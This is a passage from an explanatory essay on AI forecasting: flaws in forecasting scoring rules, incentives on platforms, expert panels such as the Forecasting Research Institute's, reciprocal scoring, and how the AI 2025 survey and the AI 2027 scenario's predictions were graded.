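She therefore gains by saying 75%. In general, if she believes the chance is q and the early period makes up a share w of the question's full length, her best forecast is

q / (q + (1 − q)w)

If an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks of a year-long question, and no chance afterwards, the formula gives 74%. The shorter the early period, the more the forecaster should exaggerate. Questions about whether a company will release a model or announce a deal before a deadline often have this structure.

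Sempere and Lawsen found a pattern of this kind in a Good Judgment Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's probability was suspiciously high at the start. Forecasters may learn bad habits from misleading scores, or those whose habits happen to suit the rule may rise in the rankings. Sempere and Lawsen did not think people were deliberately exploiting the rule.

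The remedy is to divide by the question's planned length, even if it closes early. In the example, an honest forecast would then score 0.120 and an exaggerated one 0.131. Metaculus already did this, but forecasters therefore earn fewer points on questions that resolve early, which surprised so many new users that the site added an explanation.

Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had known about the flaw since the IARPA tournament and had pointed it out to the agency, but that other participants had voted against correcting it. The company's private platform for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule. Sempere and Lawsen reported no correction in their 2021 paper to the public site, where the company recruits new superforecasters from among the best performers. They guessed that the flaw had little effect on earlier research, because exploiting it might have improved a team's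 score by 10% to 20%, whereas the company says its superforecasters beat rival teams by 35% to 72%.

Even a proper scoring rule can distort which questions people answer. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.16 and knows that an event has exactly a 50% chance. Her honest forecast will score 0.25, which makes her average worse. To protect her average, she would have to skip every question where the chance is between 20% and 80%, and those are the questions where other people most need help. Metaculus had the opposite problem because it rewarded activity more. Lawsen and Sempere, one of whom was among its top 50 forecasters, estimated that someone who copied the community's median on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months.

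### Why forecasters leave and keep quiet

Good forecasters have little financial reason to spend much time on a platform. Sempere says in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that platforms mostly don't pay forecasters, and even the well-funded ones pay badly. Metaculus's $50,000 prize pool came to about $560 per question before the winners divided it. Forecasting therefore remains a hobby, and people give it up as their careers advance and their time becomes more valuable. Platform staff leave too, and a project such as the AI tournament often ends when the person behind it leaves.

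Forecasters who stay in a ranked contest have reason to hide what they know, because a useful comment helps their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen found that the ten leading forecasters on Metaculus had commented on a median of 9% of the questions they answered, though one had commented on 60%. One top-ten forecaster admitted to commenting less over time, especially in contests with prize money, after "realizing that it's better for me not to share". After the first round, the organisers of the AI tournament began to require at least three comments from each participant.

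Organisers could score teams instead of individuals, or reward each person partly for the accuracy of the whole crowd. The second method works only if each person's score alone determines their payment, because when entrants compete for shares of a fixed prize, helping others still reduces their own share. But without a fixed prize, the organiser cannot know in advance what the contest will cost, which makes it hard to fund.

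### Questions that are costly to write and easy to ignore

Good AI forecasting questions take work to write because many of their terms need precise definitions. Sempere recalls that a colleague knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. Even the price of computation depends on the numerical precision of the calculations and on how to count money that a chip-maker invests in an AI company that then spends it on the investor's chips. For questions about "leading labs", his own group included any lab that had, in the past two years, trained a model with at least a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run at the time. Someone has to keep track of the largest runs to apply that definition.

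CSET, the research centre at Georgetown University that created Foretell, suggested combining several overlapping questions into an index, so that no single definition would decide the result. Sempere liked the idea but pointed out that it costs more and that forecasters get bored answering nearly identical questions.

Questions that are easy to resolve may be of little use. The first questions listed in the Metaculus tournament were about the number of papers on language processing by 2030, the share of software and information services in US output, and the price of graphics chips. Sempere could not see what decision would depend on the answers. He suggested asking whether a particular line of safety research would succeed, or whether a funder would renew its grants, but admitted that these might make worse forecasting questions. A funder who needs such an answer may learn more from a forecaster's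 written report than from a crowd's probability.

He still thought forecasting compares tolerably with the alternatives, particularly deferring to famous intellectuals. Platforms at least show when a forecast was wrong. But a good score on ordinary questions can mislead. Someone who gives a worldwide catastrophe a 2% chance each year will, in most years, score slightly worse than someone who gives it no chance at all. If 2% is right, it will take 50 years on average before a catastrophe shows that the second forecaster was wrong.

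### Foretell's changes of host

The public can read the forecasts for free, so someone else has to pay for the software and for staff to write questions. A platform's future can depend on its host, as Foretell's did. CSET, which Open Philanthropy had largely funded from the start, launched Foretell in 2020 to inform US policy on technology and security. In 2022 the platform became INFER under a University of Maryland laboratory that does research for US defence and intelligence agencies. RAND, a policy research organisation that works mainly for governments, later took over and now runs it as the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

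All three hosts advise the US government, so they had a use for the forecasts beyond the public track record. That probably helped the platform survive its moves between them, whereas the Metaculus tournament ended when its funding period did. But a change of host can weaken the incentive to forecast honestly over several years, because forecasters may doubt that their scores will still matter.

A question on Foretell asked forecasters whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. A forecaster in the site's top 1% commented that a case would earn him a lot of points, but that the question could resolve to "no" only years later, when, he wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions". By January 2025 the site no longer used the name Foretell.

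## Expert panels and questions that resolve too late

Forecasting platforms take anyone who signs up, so researchers who want to hear from specialists have to recruit them. These researchers often ask about events too distant for an ordinary contest, such as the automation of all human work or the extinction of humanity. Three projects have done this: AI Impacts' surveys of machine-learning researchers, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025.

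### Recruiting and paying the experts

AI Impacts invited people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to take surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists these among the surveys that pay people for taking part, regardless of accuracy. AI Impacts publishes the combined answers without names and doesn't score the respondents. It has matched some people's answers across surveys to see whether their views changed, but outsiders cannot look up how accurate any respondent's forecasts were.

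The answers depended heavily on the wording. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median date by which machines would be able to do every task better than people was more than sixty years earlier than the median date for automating every occupation, and in one survey it was 69 years earlier. The gap surprised AI Impacts, since an occupation consists of tasks. It mentioned as one possible cause that the question about all occupations came after several about particular jobs. Respondents weren't being scored, so they had little reason to check whether their answers were consistent.

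The Forecasting Research Institute held its persuasion tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 domain experts in subjects such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They exchanged arguments for months and could revise their forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money rewarded persuading others, correctly forecasting lesser events such as a small pandemic, or guessing what other people would answer, because nobody could collect a prize after extinction. The work was demanding, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

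The Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and plans to survey it every month for at least three years. The first three surveys drew 339 experts: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Murphy and colleagues wanted the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult, and they pay them more than the superforecasters, who have proven forecasting records. An expert who completes every survey receives $2,000 a year, and a superforecaster receives $1,000. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, so experts earned about $227 an hour and superforecasters about $56. Both groups can also win prizes for accuracy and for the quality of their written reasons.

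| | AI Impacts surveys | 2022 tournament | Panel from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Authors at machine-learning conferences | 89 domain experts, 80 superforecasters | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the public |
| Reward | For taking part | For persuasion, accuracy and predicting others' answers | For taking part, accuracy and good reasons |
| Scoring | None | Against outcomes or other people's answers | Against outcomes or the panel's later judgement |
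| Forecasts published under names | No | No, by group | No, by group |
| Individual track records published | No | No | No, but members can compare their own accuracy with others' |

The panel's questions have written resolution criteria, and the Institute scores the answers with proper scoring rules. It uses the Brier score for probabilities. For quantities, it usually asks for three quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a specified chance of falling at or below. The median expert put a 25% chance on AI assisting 9% or less of US work hours in 2030. If the true share turns out to be 14%, the penalty for that figure is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, and if it turns out to be 4%, the penalty is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75. The penalty is three times as large for an outcome below the figure as for one equally far above it, because the expert considered an outcome below it only a third as likely.

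Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the best performers could still encourage extreme forecasts, as they do in other contests. They had not yet published the full method for awarding prizes, but they promise that answering a question will never reduce anyone's chance of winning, so members have no reason to skip hard ones. Several members have declined questions on which they had inside information.

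The experts who accept an invitation differ from those who don't. Employees of the leading AI companies made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about AI, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the makeup of the invitation list, and the main results barely changed. Reweighting gives more influence to the company employees who responded, but it can't add the knowledge of those who didn't respond.

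### How the tournament forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. That September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the two groups. Four of the results it discussed concerned AI. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH and MMLU, which Steinhardt's contest also covered, and QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension. The fourth was the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

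| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought these results unlikely, but the experts gave them about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. Over all 38 questions, though, the groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst participant groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be luck.

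The experts lost their advantage partly on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have done well on the AI questions and badly on the climate questions, so the experts' better AI forecasts are weak evidence that they understood AI better.

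Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did no better than continuing the trend.

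### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-run scores to judge whose views about the distant future deserved more trust. They sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants gave about the same range of estimates as the least accurate.

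Luck in the short-run scores could hide a real relationship between skill and people's estimates of long-run risk. Suppose the two correlate at 0.3, but only a fifth of the variation in the scores comes from skill. The correlation between the scores and the risk estimates would then be about 0.3 × √0.2 ≈ 0.13, below the roughly 0.15 needed for statistical significance with 169 people. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, so they are also a poor test of judgement about AI. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

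In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. Those most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues think people look for evidence to confirm their beliefs when they face less risk of an embarrassing score.

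If this is right, people who expect to be scored are more disciplined mainly on questions that will resolve soon. But a disciplined forecaster who sincerely believes that AI is safe for the next three years and very dangerous afterwards would also give moderate short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones.

### The objection that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, have argued that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but nobody has a comparable record of civilisations that built advanced AI, or a tested theory from which to calculate the risk. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement. Scores cannot show whose judgement is good, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if humanity died out,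 and the question could stay open for decades if it did not.

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and another puts it at 10%, and both spread the risk evenly over the years. After ten years without a catastrophe, an observer who had trusted them equally should shift the odds toward the first forecaster by little more than 1%. But if a costly safety law is worth passing only when the risk is above 5%, the two forecasters already disagree about whether to pass it.

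AGI forecasts have a milder form of the problem. They can eventually be scored, but a forecast for 2045 will resolve long after governments must decide on the laws it was meant to inform. A good record on questions that resolve within a year helps only if the same skill carries over to longer-range ones.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, answered a similar objection, that the accuracy of long-range forecasts soon falls to chance. They treat it as a reason to find out how far ahead people can see and how early a warning must arrive to be useful, and they do not claim that anyone can see decades ahead. They think the most valuable participants will probably be people who quickly revise their beliefs in response to news, so that governments can adjust their policies in small steps. Given how many lives are at stake, they think even a modest gain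 in foresight over one to five years would be worth a great deal.

One proposal is to score people on early warning signs. If experts believe that AI might severely disrupt white-collar work by 2040, organisers can ask them which events in the next few years would make that more likely, then score forecasts of those events. Good signs are closely related to the distant outcome and overlap little with one another.

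Suppose the distant outcome has a 10% chance, and a certain sign would appear 80% of the time if that outcome were on its way and 20% of the time otherwise. If the sign appears, Bayes' rule raises the chance to

0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 31%

Scoring can test how well forecasters predict the sign, but not the 80% and 20% figures, which are also personal judgements about the distant future and determine how much anyone should change their estimate. The reply therefore makes a good case for short-range forecasting as part of work on long-range risks, but it does not justify a bare claim that extinction has a 5% or 10% chance. Narayanan himself co-wrote the paper on the 2025 panel, which mostly asks about nearer and more measurable things, such as electricity use and investment.

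### Scoring forecasters against each other

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody can resolve in time. This method rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of good forecasters will say.

1. An organiser picks ten people who did well on earlier questions and assigns them at random to two teams of five. The teams may not communicate.
2. The organiser asks for the chance that an engineered pandemic will kill at least 100 million people by 2050. Each person has to predict the median answer of the other team.
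3. The members of team B answer 2%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 15%, so their median is 4%.
4. A member of team A who answered 5% receives a penalty of (0.05 − 0.04)² = 0.0001, and one who answered 20% receives 0.0256. The organiser scores team B against team A's median in the same way.

With this method, everyone gets a score the next day instead of in 2050. Karger and colleagues suggest pairing every long-range question in a tournament with such a question. They also suggest using the method for questions that no outcome will ever settle, such as which of several explanations is the most insightful.

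Each team is trying to guess the other's answers, so the method draws out honest beliefs only if the truth is the easiest thing to agree on. If all the forecasters expected each other to say 50%, they would all say 50% and get a perfect score. Each forecaster has to believe that the members of the other team are competent, will study the question and will report their best estimate. A forecaster's own careful answer is then the best prediction of theirs. The organisers must also prevent the teams from colluding or settling on a convenient number, which Karger and colleagues admit takes well-designed ground rules.

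Experiments give reciprocal scoring some support. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), the method's inventors randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, an ordinary proper scoring rule or no accuracy incentive. People under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive, and slightly but not significantly less accurate than those under the proper rule. They took as long over the questions and consulted as many sources. However, the set-up was closer to scoring people against a stand-in for the true answer than to having two teams predict each other. In the inventors' other study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many Covid-19 deaths various policies would prevent. This study demonstrated the method more than it tested it, because nobody can observe how many people would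 have died under a policy that was not adopted.

Even if everyone is honest and careful, the method cannot detect a mistake that both teams share. The Olympiad question shows how serious this could be. Suppose the organisers had scored it in 2022 against the superforecasters' 2.3%, and one participant privately thought the chance was 30%.

| Answer in 2022 | Reciprocal penalty in 2022 | Brier score after the gold medal |
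|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 0.08 | 0.49 |

The participant with the better forecast would have received the worse reciprocal score. If she knew what the others thought, she would have had a reason to answer 2.3% and keep her information to herself. Forecasters who worry about their reputation feel the same pull towards the consensus, but here the scoring rule creates it.

A similar doubt applies to one of the tournament's findings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of risk. These participants may have had generally better judgement. Or they may have held views near the middle of the group, which would have let them predict it fairly well by assuming that others thought as they did. In that case, their success would not be evidence about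 the actual risk.

Karger and colleagues call scores against outcomes the "gold standard" and scores against other people's judgements the "silver standard". They would trust the silver standard only where it can be shown to reduce noise or bias, or to help predict things that can be measured. Organisers can check this on questions that resolve within a few years, but for forecasts of 2100 they have to assume that what worked over the short run still works.

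### A forecast of opinions reported as a probability

The 2025 panel's first survey had a related problem. The Institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that does not replace human workers. In the rapid one, AI systems match or surpass the best humans in most fields. The moderate one falls between them. The survey then asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. On average the experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

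In the November 2025 report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the world most closely resembling the rapid scenario. But the Institute had asked about the share of people who would hold an opinion, as readers on an online forum objected. That share can differ a good deal from the chance that the opinion is right.

The Institute scores single estimates of this kind by their squared error, so a respondent's best answer is the average share they expect. The table gives that answer for three imaginary respondents.

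| Respondent's own probability of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Best answer to the survey question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 23% | 85% | 20% | 35% |
| 5% | 85% | 20% | 23% |

The answer equals the respondent's own probability if the panel is certain to be unanimous and right, as in the first row. In the other rows the panel is divided and sometimes wrong, so experts who give rapid progress only a 5% chance could still produce a published average of 23%. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. If the Institute penalised the distance from the true share instead of the squared distance, the second respondent should answer 20%, because that is the likelier of the two shares she expects.

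Few people would work this out during a survey, especially since the scenario descriptions filled several pages. One superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that he had given his own probability of each scenario. If others did the same, the average mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can separate them now.

The critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, so respondents who expected almost no progress had no suitable option. The critics added that the label "slow" might lead others to regard substantial progress as the minimum. One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to pick the closest match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

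The authors also defended asking about the panel's answers. People in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct question could not be scored, but anyone can count how many panel members choose each answer. The authors trust the panel as a whole more than any one member. An expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give useful information by predicting what the others will say. They added that each of the report's main findings rested on several questions, so this one had little effect on those findings.

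The Institute nevertheless corrected the report. In the revised text, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but readers can no longer learn from it how likely the experts think rapid progress is, which is what most of them wanted to know. One critic suggested asking each expert for both a direct probability, to learn what they believe, and a prediction of the panel's answers, which can be scored. This would take respondents some extra time, but it would also show how often the two answers differ.

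### What anonymity gains and costs

The panel's published results attribute forecasts to groups of experts, not to individuals. An employee of an AI company can therefore forecast slower progress than her chief executive has promised without the press attributing the forecast to her. A professor can be badly wrong without embarrassment, which matters to people with established reputations who would gain little from a good score. Samotin and colleagues interviewed intelligence officials, some of whom described a similar fear of leaving a record of mistakes.

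Anonymity can also make forecasts more honest. Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasters who can advertise a place among the top few have a reason to gamble on extreme answers, even when the payment rules reward honesty. Hiding the winners' names removes that reason, though the organisers may have to pay more to make up for the lost prestige.

The Institute plans to identify its most accurate members and compare their views with everyone else's, which would make the group's forecasts more useful. But individual records would remain private, which leaves out people who have to decide which expert to believe. Policymakers are inclined to consult the experts on this panel, and a senator choosing between two of them as witnesses would still not know which had the better record. A panellist with a poor record could also go on making confident predictions in public.

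Some projects let forecasters choose whether to be named. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Top Forecasters* (2025) page ranks people who predict the results of academic studies, but shows their names only if they change a setting. In August 2025 the person with the most predictions, 647 across 80 studies, was listed as "Anonymous" and was evidently willing to do a lot of forecasting without public credit. If people can choose after seeing their scores, those with good records will reveal themselves and the rest will stay hidden. To prevent this, forecasters would have to decide before the first question resolves.

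The Institute could also publish every member's forecasts under a permanent code number. Outsiders could then check calibration and see whether the same people stay accurate from year to year, without learning their names. The difficulty would be hiding which member each code belongs to. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026), a theoretical paper about expert panels, considers publishing only the number of members with a conflict of interest, and notes that this protects nobody if outsiders can already work out each person's position from public affiliations. The 2025 panel includes 12 people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI. Outsiders might quickly identify some of them if each code came with a profession, an employer and a few paragraphs of written reasons.

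No one knows how many experts would refuse to take part under their own names. The panel had few employees of the leading companies even though it reports results by group rather than by name, so publicity cannot be the only thing keeping them away. The Institute could measure the effect of publicity by asking a random half of its next invitees to agree in advance to be named when the results are published, then comparing how many in each half accept.

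## The AI 2027 authors and the yearly AI forecasting survey

Several people behind *AI 2027* have forecast under their own names and published their results, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute keeps its panellists' individual scores private. *AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies fully automate programming and then, during 2027, build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024.

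Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who didn't check the scenario's date could mistake it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. OpenAI hired him about a year after the scenario appeared. His *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland, who had also entered Steinhardt's benchmark contest, ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative. People whose earlier forecasts earned them a job or a reputation probably have more reason than most commentators to let others check their next ones.

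### Eleven questions about 2025

In late 2024 Lifland and a colleague worked with AI Digest, a website that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, to write a survey about the coming year. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes its eleven questions. Five were about the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025, and four about the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The last two covered AI companies' revenue and public concern about technology.

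The organisers tried to close loopholes in the rules. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, they accepted only scores from a single attempt at each problem, because a working programmer cannot see the hidden tests and keep trying. They left out Google's revenue because its income from AI is hard to separate from its other income.

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and its 421 respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

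| Question | Figure given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
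| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 percentage points too low, and those made afterwards were about 10 points too high. The errors offset each other in the combined median.

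Some respondents also started from figures that were too low. The organisers told them that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45%. The revenue figure relied on OpenAI's sales in August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the older figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, still far too low because revenue grew almost fivefold. Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey, but she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

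Respondents could add a range they considered 80% likely to contain the answer. On average, 77% of the ranges contained it, but only 58% did for revenue. The 77% average suggests good calibration, but everyone forecast the same seven outcomes, so a few more or fewer surprises would have changed it considerably.

The questions about OpenAI's risk ratings show how much a result can depend on who resolves the question. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. Epoch AI's final table records that all three happened. The organisers voided a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI had stopped rating it.

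In May 2025, however, Binksmith and colleagues had written that they would also void the weapons question because OpenAI had changed how it measured that risk. If the question counts as a yes, the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. If it is voided, their score is 0.14.

### The leaderboard

AI Digest ranked 413 respondents on a public leaderboard and let them choose whether to show their names. Scores ran from about −6 to 2, where higher is better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) reports that, of the three staff members who took part under their own names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo was at a disadvantage because he had answered before OpenAI announced o3. He ranked 8th among the 138 people who answered before the announcement, and Vollmer ranked 8th among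 the 275 who answered later.

All three expected too much progress on at least one benchmark. Vollmer fell furthest behind on SWE-bench Verified, and the other two on RE-Bench. They did better than most on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose less than the median forecast.

If ranks were pure luck, three people picked at random would all finish in the top 41 about once in a thousand tries. But colleagues who discuss AI every day tend to make similar forecasts, so they tend to be lucky together. If their forecasts had been identical, the chance would have been one in ten. Any staff who did badly could also be among those who stayed anonymous. The result is encouraging for the team, but it takes several hundred questions to tell good forecasters from slightly better ones, and the survey had far fewer.

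Lifland committed to staying anonymous because he chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved. This kept him from winning public credit under rules he had written, but it didn't stop his colleagues from doing so. It also means readers cannot find out how one of the best-known forecasters in the field performed. An outside judge would have solved both problems, if the organisers could have found someone willing to read the technical reports behind each benchmark score.

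### Why short and long timelines scored alike

Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, the first group scored −0.014 on average and the second scored +0.059. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer either group.

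The groups disagreed somewhat about benchmarks, and those with short timelines generally predicted higher scores. But people can also expect human-level AI to take decades because they think benchmarks measure the wrong things. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. According to Epoch AI, he and Lifland differ mainly over how much people can infer from benchmark progress about when human-level AI will arrive.

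Suppose the 2025 results had a probability of 30% under the short-timelines view and 33% under the long-timelines view. An observer who started with even odds should then raise the probability of the long-timelines view only from 50% to 52%. People who expected human-level AI later forecast the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it sooner. This undermines a "naive" reading of the survey suggested by the AI Futures Project, in which accurate benchmark forecasts imply that human-level AI is on track for 2030, the respondents' median date.

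The survey also had few real sceptics. Since 90% of respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, most of the "long timelines" group expected it in the 2030s. Their scores are weak evidence of how well someone who expects it in 2080 or never would forecast.

### How the authors graded their own scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they concluded that progress on the numerical predictions was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. They published every numerical prediction and verdict in a spreadsheet so that readers could redo the calculation, unlike OpenAI when it declared that it had built a research intern.

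Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the type of average. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because computing power makes up almost half the list and was mostly on schedule. If the seven computing predictions averaged 95%, for example, the other eight would have averaged about 58%.

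The AI 2027 authors preferred to weight by category because they are less interested in how much computing power companies have than in what AI can do with it. That is a sensible reason, but if they had published the weights with the scenario, they would have avoided any suspicion of choosing a convenient average.

The choice affects their forecast because they use the pace to adjust the scenario's dates. In the scenario, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence takes all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from about 32 months (21/0.65) to about 51 months (33/0.65) after publication.

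| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Leap begins | Leap ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average by category | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | Authors' headline figure | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of all 15 predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of all 15 predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved their own range to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

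### How another grader could reach a different figure

Graders can also disagree about individual predictions. *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. Its authors later put the best actual score at 74.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), by an outside grader, credited the same model with 80% and a later one with 82% at the end of September, and called the forecast remarkably close. The two gradings probably used results from different test settings, since companies often publish a higher score for a model that makes several attempts. Unlike the survey, the scenario's forecast had no rule for handling such scores.

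The score for METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete at a given success rate, depends on which forecast it is compared with. The time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' forecasting model that matched the scenario's dates. But the graph they originally published contained an error, and growth was only 66% of the pace shown on that graph. The 104% figure is more useful for judging whether the underlying model was right, and the 66% figure for checking what the authors told the public.

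In its replies to readers, the AI Futures Project team said its grade for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, was arguably too harsh, but it let the grade stand. The team now thinks it overestimated uplift from the start. Suppose it had expected uplift to rise from 10% to 20% during 2025, and later decided that uplift had risen from zero to 10%. Measured from the original starting point, progress would be zero, even though uplift had increased by exactly as much as the team predicted.

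Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed the rest of the text qualitatively and found most of it on schedule. They said that agents had struggled to attract many users, as predicted, but that the race between companies was closer than they had expected, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine. They admitted that a passage on training models to follow written principles had been an easy prediction, because companies were already doing this when the scenario came out.

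Readers questioned several of these verdicts. One asked how often companies would have to update a model for "frequently" to be correct. Another pointed out that the authors had graded statements about "Agent-1", a fictional model, as mostly correct, although no real model could yet handle tasks as long as Agent-1 could. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong added that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" (reliably has the intended goals) until something goes wrong. These objections don't affect the 65%, which comes only from the numbers, but they weaken the claim that the story as a whole was on course.

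One reader would have put the overall pace of progress at 75% to 80% of the scenario's, and another got an estimate of 70% from ChatGPT. A grader who accepted all of the authors' numerical verdicts could defend any figure from 58% to 84%, and one who changed some verdicts could go outside that range. But in all of these estimates, progress was slower than in the scenario.

Other graders of AI forecasts handle such choices differently. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions and has counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. It publishes two success rates: 48% with no credit for partial hits, and 57% with half credit. But because the predictions are graded only as hits, partial hits or misses, an easy success counts as much as a surprising one. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is an outsider's assessment of a different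 essay, which predicted AGI by 2027. It lists in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for a grader to explain away later results.

### The revision of August 2026

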